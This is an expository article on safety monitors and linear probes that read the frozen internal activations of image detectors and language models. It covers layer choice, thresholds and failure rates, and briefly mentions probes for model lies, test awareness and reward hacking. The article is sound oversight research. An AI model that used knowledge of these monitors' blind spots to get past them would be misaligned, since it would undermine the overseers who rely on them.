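# Feeding a safety monitor from the intermediate layers of a frozen neural network

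## The basic arrangement: a frozen network and a separate monitor

A safety monitor for a neural network is a separate program that runs beside the network and raises an alarm when it detects signs of a problem, such as a camera image unlike the training data, a probable mistake, a hardware fault, or a user who wants help with a cyberattack. Some monitors read the intermediate numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer, without changing the network. Engineers have attached these monitors to image classifiers, object detectors for self-driving cars, and large language models, including Google's Gemini.

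### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a calculation divided into steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it to the next layer. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes the network as a set of nested functions. With three layers, the output is f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), where x is the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph.

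In the simplest networks, each number in the new list comes from one neuron. The neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A popular choice is ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 receives 3 and 4, the sum is 6 − 4 = 2, and it passes on 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is 2 − 4 = −2, and it passes on 0. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations. They differ from input to input, while the weights of a finished network stay the same.

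Training sets the network's weights. A training program runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Inference is the later use of the network on new inputs, in one sweep from the first layer to the last (a forward pass). A frozen network's weights no longer change, either in use or while someone trains a monitor on it.

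### Attaching the monitor

Call the network that does the main task the base network, and cut it in two at some layer. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, a survey of monitors for systems that interpret sensor data, use Φ for the part before the cut and Ψ for the part after it. The activations at the cut are z. With a monitor m that returns a score s, the arrangement comes to three lines:

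z = Φ(x)

y = Ψ(z) = Ψ(Φ(x))

s = m(z)

The monitor m receives a read-only copy of z, called a tap, and raises an alarm when s passes some threshold. The base network computes z from the input x, then computes the output y from z. Since y depends on x, Φ and Ψ but not on m, an engineer could replace m with a better monitor, or a useless one, without changing the base network's answer to any input. The tap doesn't require a second run of the base network, because the forward pass already computes z.

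The monitor can still affect the network during training. The usual training method passes the error backwards through every calculation that contributed to it, and the calculations behind m(z) include Φ. Without a safeguard, training would adjust the weights of Φ to reduce the monitor's error, and y would change as a result. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, prevent this with a software instruction that stops the backward pass at z, or by keeping the monitor's parameters separate from the network's. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, first run the language model over a set of labelled prompts and collect the activations from a middle layer. After the model has finished running, they train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input, on the collected data.

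The user may still not receive y. In *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019), the combined system returns either the network's classification or a warning that amounts to "do not know". In the Gemini design, a high score can trigger a safeguard in place of further text. For vehicles, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), lists handing control back to the driver and emergency braking among the usual reactions. It warns that a handover is hazardous when there is little time to react and that sudden braking on a motorway may itself be unsafe. The monitor therefore affects the surrounding system, and a false alarm can do harm even though the base network's calculation is unchanged.

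### What makes a monitor non-intrusive

Schotschneider and colleagues set three conditions for a non-intrusive monitor: it operates outside the base network, does not modify that network, and can observe its inputs, internal representations or outputs. They argue that the network therefore keeps its certification and needs no retraining, and that the monitor can be added to an existing system.

The word "non-intrusive" has an earlier and narrower use. In *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks*, Sivamani, Sahay and El Gamal (2020) used it to mean that they trained their detectors independently of a frozen image classifier, so that others could add them to off-the-shelf networks. These include networks whose parameters are not public, though the owner would still have to give the detectors access to the network's hidden layers.

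Both uses concern the network's weights and structure, and neither sets a limit on time or memory. A monitor could satisfy all three conditions and still slow the base network by competing with it for the same processor. Non-interference is stricter because it requires that the monitor leave the base network's outputs unchanged and affect its timing and resources only within a stated limit.

Unlike a program that only reads activations, one that edits them replaces z with an altered version z′, and the rest of the network continues from there to produce the output Ψ(z′). Some techniques can work either way. For example, Ferreira and colleagues describe a proposal to truncate the activations of the second-to-last layer to get better estimates of uncertainty. If the truncated values replace the originals, the classifier's answers can change. If the program instead truncates a copy and runs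 the last layer again on that copy, the original y stays the same, but this requires some extra calculation.

Monte Carlo dropout is also hard to classify. It runs the network several times on the same input, switching off randomly chosen neurons each time, and treats a wide spread of answers as a sign of uncertainty. Schotschneider and colleagues classify it as output monitoring, while Ferreira and colleagues classify it as a mechanism internal to the model. The second label seems better, because the method needs access to the network's structure and changes how the network runs, even though the weights do not change.

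A developer can also build the warning into the network from the start. In "learning with rejection", the developer trains the classifier and its option to decline an answer together, as one model. Joint training can improve performance on the particular task, but any change to the warning then requires retraining the whole model. Ferreira and colleagues point out that this fits badly with the common practice of starting from an openly available network. They also see value in giving the two jobs to different people, so that a safety team can develop an external monitor later without having built the network.

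### Input, inside or output

A monitor can read x, z or y, and each choice has a price.

An input monitor uses nothing from the base network, so engineers can develop it separately. It is good at detecting sensor defects and changes in lighting or weather. One application in the survey by Ferreira and colleagues is finding water droplets in a car's camera images. But two networks trained on the same data may learn different features and fail on different pictures, and a monitor that reads only the picture gets no direct evidence of which one will fail.

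An output monitor is the simplest to install and takes very little compute to run. Many classifiers end with softmax, a function that turns the final scores into probabilities that add up to one. A monitor can treat a low top probability as a warning, but a high one offers little reassurance. When Cheng and colleagues showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a classifier trained on handwritten digits, it reported some digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1 for around 4,000 of them. Henzinger and colleagues explain that this happens because nobody trains these networks to lower their confidence on new kinds of input. Cheng and colleagues partly fixed the problem by dividing the scores by 3 before applying softmax and rejecting every answer with a probability below 0.6. This filtered out much of the clothing and kept the performance on digits. However, evidence in the survey by Ferreira and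 colleagues suggests that methods relying on such confidence scores are worse at catching actual errors than at catching unfamiliar inputs.

The activations, z, lie between the input x and the output. Because z is computed from x, it can't contain any information about x that x lacks, but the layers turn the data into a form that a simple classifier can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, printed once as a picture and once as raw computer code. The code contains more information, but only the picture would warn a person in time to escape. The activations also retain far more detail than the output. Near the end of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, one block of layers produces 7 × 7 × 2,048 numbers for a single photograph, about 100,000 in all, while the output consists of 1,000 class scores.

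The weakness here is that someone has to choose the layer. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidelines for doing so, and different layers and methods work best on different datasets. The monitor's builder also needs access to the inside of the network, which a customer who rents a model over the internet usually lacks. Schotschneider and colleagues write that internal monitors often need a lot of computation, whereas Henzinger and colleagues report no significant overhead for theirs. Both can be right, since the amount of computation depends heavily on what m does with the numbers.

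Schotschneider and colleagues rate internal monitoring above monitoring at the other two places for ordinary errors, unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks. They based this rating on the published literature and did not test the monitors against each other. Ferreira and colleagues are more cautious. They find that studies use different evaluation methods and reach conflicting results, and that several methods that did well in their original papers did poorly in a later comparison. The advantage of internal monitors is therefore plausible, but it has to be shown separately for each network and each type of failure. Both surveys favour combining monitors.

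### What the monitors look for

The basic difficulty is that the correct answers aren't available at run time. If a car's network misses a pedestrian, the monitor has no record that a pedestrian was there, so it has to rely on indirect signs of the error.

One such sign is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the data used to train the base network. Examples include a street scene in fog, an overturned truck, or a dog crossing the road when the network has no category for dogs and so cannot give a correct answer.

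Detecting wrong predictions is a separate goal from detecting unfamiliar inputs. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote, the best image classifier on the ImageNet benchmark got about 9% of test pictures wrong, even though they came from the same source as its training pictures. They argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they detect incorrect predictions, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. That seems right for a safety device, though it makes the monitor's task harder. Attackers can also cause errors on purpose with adversarial inputs, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough that the classifier gets them wrong.

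A less obvious use of a monitor is to detect hardware faults. A fault in a chip or in memory can corrupt a calculation without crashing the program, which engineers call silent data corruption. One monitor in the survey by Schotschneider and colleagues summarises the distribution of activations in an image network and uses decision trees to classify deviations as possible silent errors. Cheng and colleagues instead leave hardware faults to conventional safety engineering, such as the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262.

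In cases of misuse, the base network may be working perfectly, and the problem is what the user wants from it. Kramár and colleagues built their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to identify because they closely resemble requests from people who defend computer systems. Monitors of language models may also have to cover the model's own conduct. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and the pursuit of unsanctioned strategies among the things that effective monitoring can detect.

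The monitor's target also determines what data the builder needs. Henzinger and colleagues could reuse the classifier's training set to flag unfamiliar images, without needing examples of such images. A misuse probe needs labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests, and someone has to decide what counts as harmful.

### From thermometers to alarms

The idea began as a research tool. In 2016 Alain and Bengio fitted a linear classifier to each layer of an image network to see how well that layer's activations predicted the right answer. They compared these "probes" to thermometers placed at many different locations. A year later Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, froze an image classifier and trained a small detector, branching off one of its inner layers, to estimate the probability that an attacker had altered the picture. Cheng, Nührenberg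 and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded which neurons in a late layer switched on for the training images and flagged any new input whose pattern was too far from the record. In 2019 Henzinger and colleagues recorded ranges of values instead of on-off patterns. Later work applied probes to language models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests a linear probe that reads all the layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) puts activation probes at "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring system, with a model-based reviewer at the next layer. By October 2026 Wu and Wei, in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, were describing probes as a standard tool for monitoring language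 models in real time.

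## How an internal activation becomes the monitor's input, and which layer to read

Engineers build nearly all language-model probes and image-network monitors by the same procedure, although the two detect different things. They run labelled inputs through the frozen base network, store the activations z from some layer, fit the monitor to those stored values alone, and set an alarm threshold on held-out data. In use, the monitor scores z from the same layer and compares the score with that threshold.

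### Fitting the monitor

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe the procedure for a probe on Beam, a large language model from Reflection AI. They used 52,387 conversations for training, 6,390 for validation and 6,282 for testing. A judge built on another language model had split each conversation into chunks and labelled nearly every chunk harmful or harmless. The researchers ran the conversations through the frozen Beam, including those written by other models, because the probe will only ever receive Beam's activations. For each token (a word or part of a word), they recorded the 5,120 numbers entering one of the network's blocks.

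A monitor that predicts the base network's own mistakes needs a different kind of label. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, built monitors for two object detectors that find vehicles and people in camera pictures. They trained each detector, froze it, and ran it on pictures it had not trained on. If the detector missed at least one annotated object, they labelled the picture an error. A network usually makes fewer mistakes on its own training data, so a monitor fitted to that data would have few mistakes to learn from. Because these labels are specific to one detector, engineers have to produce them again if the manufacturer installs a new version. Labels that mark conversations as harmful can be reused, since whether a conversation is harmful doesn't depend on which model reads it.

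Kramár and colleagues fit their Gemini probes by minimising the cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for yes-or-no labels:

loss = −[ℓ log p + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p)], with p = σ(m(z))

Here ℓ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. A harmful prompt with p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with p = 0.1 adds 2.3. The training program made 1,000 passes through the data, but the language model processed each prompt only once because the program used stored activations. Storing the activations also reduces the compute needed to try many monitors on the same z.

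Activations from long texts are hard to store. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for the 2.1 billion tokens in the Beam training set would fill about 22 terabytes. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts took more than ten times the resources for similar results, and they left them out of the training data.

Fitting can also be much simpler than this. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) describes a method that only records ranges. For each class an image classifier can report, the method collects the activations of the training images the classifier put in that class, keeping right and wrong answers apart. It clusters similar activations and stores the lowest and highest value of every neuron in each cluster. These ranges form a "box" for each cluster. If a new z falls only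 in a box from right answers, the monitor accepts the classification. If z falls in boxes of both kinds, the verdict is "uncertainty", and in all other cases the monitor rejects. The monitor needs the reported class to pick the boxes, so it can't give a verdict until the forward pass has finished.

### Setting the threshold

The fitted monitor outputs a score, so it also needs a threshold above which it raises the alarm. Kramár and colleagues pick the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms on the validation data, with the heaviest weight on false alarms for ordinary harmless prompts. They draw the validation prompts from a different mix of sources than the test prompts so that the threshold is not tuned to the test.

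Alfano and colleagues set their threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. On test conversations from the same sources, it flagged 5.44% of the harmless ones. With the same threshold, it flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from an outside collection. It flagged about 19% of the harmless test conversations from Gray Swan, a company that stages attacks on AI models, though that estimate has a wide margin of error. A threshold that gives a 5% false positive rate on validation data may give a very different rate on real traffic, so an operator has to measure the rate again there.

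### Reading z while the network runs

The usual tool for making the copy is a hook, a small function that receives a chosen layer's output each time the layer runs. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) placed hooks at three points in a frozen network that finds road users in laser-scanner data.

In a language model, the copying happens at every token. The Beam probe updates its score after each token in the user's request and the model's reply. It keeps a memory of 128 numbers from one token to the next, so the work per token stays the same however long the conversation gets.

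The monitor must read activations from the same point in the network in training and in use. This is easy to get wrong because conventions differ between papers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) numbers layers from zero, while *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) numbers them from one. Alfano and colleagues read what enters a block, whereas *TRIM* uses what leaves it. In a transformer, the usual design of language models, neighbouring layers produce lists of the same length, so reading one layer too early or too late would worsen scores without causing an error message. Numerical precision also matters. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) runs all five models it compares in the same 16-bit format, so that differences in rounding can't distort the comparison. By the same reasoning, a developer who compresses a model after fitting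 its probe should test the probe again.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The input is x = (1, 2), and the weights of the hidden neurons are (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The activations are:

z₁ = ReLU(1·1 + 0·2) = 1

z₂ = ReLU(−1·1 + 1·2) = 1

z₃ = ReLU(0.5·1 + 0.5·2) = 1.5

With output weights (1, −1, 2), the network's answer is y = 1 − 1 + 3 = 3.

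A monitor with weights (2, −1, 0) and a bias (a constant added to the sum) of −0.5 has a score of 2·1 − 1·1 + 0·1.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, or 0.62 after the sigmoid. It raises an alarm if the threshold is 0.6 but not if it is 0.7, and y is 3 in both cases.

Suppose this input was harmless, so the monitor's correct output was 0. For the cross-entropy loss, a training step multiplies (p − ℓ) × z by a small step size and subtracts the result from the monitor's weights. Here p − ℓ is 0.62, so with a step size of 0.1, the weights become about (1.94, −1.06, −0.09) and the bias −0.56. The score drops from 0.5 to 0.17, and the sigmoid value drops from 0.62 to 0.54, which is closer to the correct output. y is still 3 because none of the six hidden weights or three output weights changed.

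If the training program had let the error flow back into the hidden layer, the same small training step for the monitor would also have changed the first neuron's weights to about (0.88, −0.25) and the second's to (−0.94, 1.12). The activations for this input would then be (0.38, 1.31, 1.5), and the network's main answer would fall by almost a third, from 3 to about 2.07.

### What "no extra preprocessing" means

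A tapped monitor needs no extra preprocessing of the input, but the activations often do need some. Before z is computed, the base network's software has already prepared the input. For a photograph, it resizes the image and rescales the pixel values. For a language model, it splits the text into tokens and adds the markers that separate user from assistant, and for a laser-scanner network, it arranges the scattered points in a grid. The monitor therefore needs no image resizer or tokeniser of its own, and nobody has to keep a second copy of that software consistent with the first.

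The activations may still need processing before a small monitor can use them, most often pooling, which reduces values from many positions to a shorter list of fixed length. Keser and Knoll average each channel of a layer over the whole picture. A channel is one grid of values that a layer computes with the same weights at every position. A layer with 2,048 channels then yields 2,048 numbers, with no record of where in the picture anything was. *TRIM* keeps the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles of each channel. Its three taps have 128, 256 and 256 channels, so each laser scan becomes 5 × 640 = 3,200 numbers, in less than a millisecond on a graphics processor.

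Texts vary in length, so a language-model probe also needs a rule for selecting or combining tokens. A common choice is to read only the last token of the prompt, because each token's activations can draw on all the tokens before it. The choice of rule can affect which layers look useful. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes to detect whether a model was processing a test rather than a real request. With last-token reading, the best results came from middle to late layers in five of six models. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the probe worked in the first few layers and performed close to chance in all the others, so for that model the researchers added a version that averages over all tokens. Other papers search over the rule and the layer together. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals* chooses the layer together with the pooling method, and *LLMs Encode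 Their Failures* (2026) chooses it together with the token position.

The next step is to rescale the activations. Some are often hundreds of times larger than others, and a monitor fitted to the raw values may respond mostly to the large ones. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* subtracts each activation's average over the training data and divides by its standard deviation, then reuses the same two numbers on all later data. This reuse matters for a safety monitor because recalculating the average on a batch of strange inputs would make their values look normal. When engineers join several layers, they also have to keep one layer from dominating the others. *TRIM* does this by scaling each layer's activation vector to the same length.

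Whether heavier processing of the activations helps is less clear. In 2023, Yatbaz et al., in *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, reported that raw activations can mislead a monitor of a camera-based detector, and that processing them first cut the share of missed errors by 14% on one driving dataset. Keser and Knoll compared a method from this line of work, which sets small activations to zero, with the raw last layer. The raw version ranked errors better in three of four combinations of detector and dataset, by small margins. The method can change very little in laser-scanner networks, because almost all of their activations are already zero. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, found that much less than 1% of the values in those networks' activation maps were nonzero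 before processing.

### Why a later layer can be easier to read

A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what any tap can offer. Let E be the event that the monitor should detect, and let the network compute z₁ from x and then z₂ from z₁ alone. Then

I(E; z₂) ≤ I(E; z₁) ≤ I(E; x)

where I(E; z) is the mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about E that comes from knowing z. So a later layer can't hold more information about E than the earlier layer it is computed from, just as z can't hold more than x.

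The small network above shows this loss. When all three hidden neurons are on, its output is x₁ − (x₂ − x₁) + (x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁, which doesn't depend on x₂. The input (1, 5) therefore also gives y = 3, but its activations are (1, 4, 3), and the original monitor scores it −2.5, compared with 0.5 for the earlier input. A monitor that reads only y would have to give both inputs the same score.

The theorem applies to information in any form, but a small monitor can use only what it can extract, so a later layer can be more useful to it than the first layer or the input itself. Suppose two sensors should agree, and the monitor should flag the readings (0, 2) and (2, 0) but not (0, 0) or (2, 2). No threshold on a weighted sum of the raw readings can do this. With weights w₁ and w₂, the scores of the two bad cases add up to 2w₁ + 2w₂, and so do the scores of the two good cases, so the bad ones can't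 both lie above a threshold that the good ones stay below. A layer with two neurons, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), where a and b are the readings, makes the cases separable. The sum of its activations is 2 for both bad cases and 0 for both good ones, so a threshold of 1 separates them. The layer does this even though it loses information, since (0, 0) and (2, 2) now produce the same activations.

Each layer may therefore do work that the monitor would otherwise have to do, but it may also discard information that the monitor needs. A linear probe depends heavily on the network's work, so it has more to gain from reading a late layer than a monitor with its own hidden layers, which could do the subtraction itself.

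The inequality also applies only to complete layers. In a language model, later layers move information between tokens, so the last token's activations at layer 20 can contain facts about the start of the prompt that were present only at other tokens at layer 5. The inequality doesn't cover pooled activations either, because an average over a late layer is not a function of the average over an early one. A pooled probe can therefore improve with depth without contradicting the inequality.

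### Evidence on early, middle and late layers

Until about 2024, monitors for camera-based object detectors mostly read the last layer of the backbone, the main stack of layers that turns a picture into features. Yatbaz and colleagues suspected that this would work badly for laser scanners (LiDAR). A scan is mostly empty space, and a distant pedestrian may return only a handful of points, which can get lost as the layers reduce the resolution. For two frozen detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, they labelled a scan an error if the detector missed at least one object. They then trained the same kind of monitor, a medium-sized image network called ResNet-18, on activations from different depths. They compared the results using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen error-free scan, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

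| What the monitor reads | AUROC, PointPillars on the Kitti dataset | AUROC, CenterPoint on the NuScenes dataset | Billions of operations per scan (Kitti) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded scan, before the backbone | 0.842 | 0.920 | 36.3 |
| Middle layer | 0.837 | 0.933 | 3.7 |
| Last layer | 0.804 | 0.892 | 1.6 |
| All three joined | 0.831 | 0.929 | 2.6 |

The last layer performed worst of the four on both datasets, by 0.03 to 0.04. Reading the encoded scan instead of the middle layer did not consistently improve the results and took about ten times as much computation, because the early grids are so large. The middle layer seems to offer the best trade-off between performance and computation here. But each detector ran on only one dataset, so the effect of the network can't be separated from that of the driving scenes.

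*TRIM*, from the same research group two years later, also monitors CenterPoint on NuScenes. The first block of CenterPoint's backbone appears to be the "middle layer" of the 2024 experiment, but this time the later layer did better. The first block alone reached an AUROC of 0.661 and the second block 0.694. A plausible explanation is that the 2024 monitor received whole activation maps, whereas *TRIM* reduces each channel to five statistics, which removes nearly all the fine spatial detail that is the main advantage of an early layer. *TRIM* also uses four successive scans, counts only objects in a corridor ahead of the car, and accepts looser matches between detections and real objects.

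The best layer to read also varies among image classifiers. Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors, one for each combination of the last four layers, 10 classes and 12 settings. The output layer worked best for a network trained on handwritten digits, but for pictures of clothing, the fourth-to-last layer beat the last three in most cases. They concluded that no general law could yet predict the best layer.

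Keser and Knoll reached a similar view of camera-based detectors using a different method. Their monitor reads four stages of the backbone and learns a weight for each. With one detector, the second stage received half the weight on KITTI, while the third received about two thirds on BDD100K, a larger and more varied dataset. The first stage received almost none on either. Keser and Knoll suggest that features from deeper stages are more robust to changes in weather and lighting. That is reasonable, but learned weights are only a rough guide to which layers a monitor could omit.

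### Choosing a layer on validation data

There is no established rule for choosing the layer, so some developers fix one in advance, as Kramár and colleagues did with a layer from the middle of Gemini. In 2026, developers more commonly fit a monitor at each of several candidate layers and keep the one that performs best on held-out data.

The number of candidate layers varies a lot. Alfano and colleagues tried layers 23, 26 and 30 of Beam. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tried five of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with probes for detecting cheating on a task. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tests all 32 layers of a model and takes the earliest one with the highest AUROC. It uses a simple probe, the line from the average activation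 of one class to the average of the other, which needs no step-by-step training. It evaluates each layer by five-fold cross-validation, splitting the training data into five parts and scoring each part with a probe fitted on the other four.

These searches show that the best layer depends on the combination of network, task, monitor and training data, so an engineer who changes one of these should repeat the search. On Beam, with the same network and task, layer 30 did best on the validation data for three monitor designs and layer 26 for two others. Wong and colleagues used layer 22 to detect cheating on programming problems and layer 18 to detect flattering wrong answers in medical chats. When they trained the medical probe on a different dataset, they used layer 27.

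Choosing the layer with the highest measured score also tends to overstate that layer's performance. Suppose 32 layers are equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measurement has a random error of about 0.02. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 measurements would average about 0.84. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. *PRISM* (2026), which probes language models that call software tools, gives a confidence interval for each layer and warns that the intervals don't account for selecting the best of many layers.

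A third set of data keeps the choice of layer from inflating the test score. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) fits probes on one set, chooses the layer on a second, and evaluates the chosen probe once on a third. It also reports the layer that would have been best on the third set, but only as an upper bound on what a perfect choice could achieve. For the probes they trained on data from the monitored tasks, Wong and colleagues instead chose the layer with the best test score, so the reported test scores are a little optimistic.

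Even careful separation fails if the validation data are unlike the real task. On Llama 3.3 70B, the standard validation procedure in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* picked layers 4 and 5 for two lie-detection probes. At those layers, the probes separated lies from honest answers weakly, or hardly better than chance, in most evaluations. The paper's main results instead use layers 22 and 36, chosen with role-play data. One likely cause of the early picks is a superficial difference between the validation examples, such as wording, that was already easy to read in the first few layers. When a search picks an unusually early layer for a subtle behaviour, the developer should suspect the validation data first.

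### One layer or several

Reading several layers should help in principle, because the monitor can combine fine detail from an early layer with the more abstract features of a later one. Keser and Knoll found that a monitor reading four stages beat one reading only the last stage by 0.02 to 0.05 in AUROC across all four combinations of detector and dataset. How the stages were combined mattered less. On the one detector and dataset where they compared methods, averaging or concatenating the stages gave an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.84 for learned weights and 0.79 for the last stage alone. The four-stage monitor did not always miss fewer errors, though. With one detector on Kitti, it missed 21% of the errors at its operating threshold, while the last-stage monitor missed 6%.

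The comparison also omits the most important baseline, a monitor that reads only the best single layer. The four-stage monitor gave most of its weight to middle stages, so some of its advantage may come from reading a better layer rather than more layers.

The 2024 experiments on laser-scanner data did compare joining all three depths with using the middle layer alone, and there the advantage of joining mostly disappeared. The joined monitor had a slightly lower AUROC on both datasets. On NuScenes, it raised false alarms on fewer error-free scans (13.5% against 20.6%), but it also caught fewer errors (86% against 91%). Moving the middle-layer monitor's threshold might have achieved much the same balance. Joining also loses detail, because the program had to shrink the larger grids to match the smallest before stacking them.

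*TRIM* tests every combination of its three taps. The first two blocks together did best, with an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.694 for the second block alone. Adding the third tap, from a later part of the network, lowered the result to 0.692. The gain from using two taps instead of one is small. The best monitor's AUROC fell by about three times as much (0.032) between the validation scenes and the test scenes, although comparing taps on the same scenes removes some of that variation. The best of the seven combinations was also picked using the test scenes, which favours it a little. The difference is clearer when the monitors are set to catch 95% of the errors. The two-block monitor then flags 76% of the error-free scans, compared with 80% for the second block alone and 83% for all three taps. None of these would be usable as a stand-alone alarm, and Yatbaz and colleagues recommend combining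 the monitor with other evidence.

The linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 reads every layer, whereas the probes on Beam and Gemini read one. On present evidence, a single layer from the middle of the network, chosen using validation data, is a sensible starting point. A second layer is worth adding only if it improves on the best single layer, because each extra layer means more numbers to copy, rescale and store.

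## Monitors for image and perception networks

Most early monitors for image networks store a summary of the activations that the training images produce, and raise an alarm when a new image's activations don't fit it. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers summarized activations by their on/off patterns, ranges, averages and percentiles. Their results are hard to compare because they did not all aim to detect the same thing.

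### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A monitor that detects only unfamiliar inputs can miss many errors, because a network can also be wrong about familiar inputs. It can also flag unfamiliar inputs that the network gets right.

Suppose a classifier gets 6% of 9,000 familiar images wrong and half of 1,000 unfamiliar ones. It makes 540 + 500 = 1,040 errors. A monitor that recognised unfamiliar images perfectly would flag all 1,000 of them. It would miss the 540 errors on familiar images, more than half the total, and raise 500 false alarms about correct answers.

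Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong outputs coincide only when an image belongs to a class the network never learned, because every answer it can give is then wrong. Errors on familiar images are usually harder to detect. Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, explains that the right and wrong answers come from the same kind of data, so a misclassified image may look ordinary in everything the monitor measures. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, agree with Ferreira and colleagues that wrong outputs are the proper target for a safety monitor and that unfamiliar inputs are a useful stand-in.

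### On/off patterns

In 2018, Cheng and colleagues proposed a monitor that records each ReLU neuron in a late layer as 1 if its output is positive and 0 if it is zero. For each class, they stored the layer's pattern of bits for every training image that the network classified correctly. When the network classifies a new image, the monitor raises an alarm if the image's pattern isn't in the stored set for the predicted class.

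Requiring an exact match would be too strict, so the monitor also accepts patterns within a chosen Hamming distance of a stored one, meaning the number of positions where the two differ. With three neurons and one stored pattern, 001, a distance of 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. A distance of 3 would add all the remaining patterns, so the monitor would never raise an alarm.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on a small classifier of handwritten digits with an accuracy of 98.81%, using the 40 neurons of its last hidden layer. Converted to counts for 10,000 validation images, their results were:

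| Allowed distance | Images flagged | Errors among them | Share of all 119 errors | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 0.4% |

At a distance of 2, nearly one in three alarms flagged a real error, but the monitor missed 100 of the 119 errors. On German traffic signs, the monitor covered only the stop-sign class. At a distance of 3, it raised alarms on 4.58% of images, and 54.54% of those were errors. These percentages fit a sample of 240 images, which would mean 6 errors among 11 alarms, too few for a reliable rate.

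When this monitor raises an alarm, the pattern is always new, because the stored set contains every pattern from the correctly classified training images. Cheng and colleagues expect this guarantee to make certification easier. But the network can still answer correctly when the pattern is new, and many of the flagged answers in both tests were correct.

They stored the patterns in binary decision diagrams, a compact data structure for sets of bit strings, which they said can handle about 200 neurons in practice. For wider layers, they suggested monitoring only the neurons with the most influence on the class score. In the traffic-sign test, they monitored a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. Henzinger and colleagues later tried to build a pattern monitor for all 84 neurons in a layer, but ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 gigabytes.

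### Boxes

In 2019 Henzinger and colleagues replaced the bits with ranges. Suppose three training images of one class produce the activations (0.2, 0.9), (0.4, 1.1) and (0.3, 1.0) in a layer with two neurons. The lowest and highest values of each neuron give the box [0.2, 0.4] by [0.9, 1.1]. If the network assigns this class to a new image with activations (0.35, 1.3), the monitor raises an alarm because the second value is above 1.1. It would accept an image with activations (0.35, 1.05).

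The monitor would also accept (0.4, 0.9), where the second value is 0.5 higher than the first, although the difference is 0.7 in all three training images. A box doesn't capture such relations between neurons, so it contains regions with no training images. To reduce this empty space, Henzinger and colleagues, and later Wu and colleagues, gave each cluster of similar activations its own box. The monitor accepts an image if its activations fall in any box for the class the network reports. Storing a box takes two numbers per neuron, no matter how many training images it covers.

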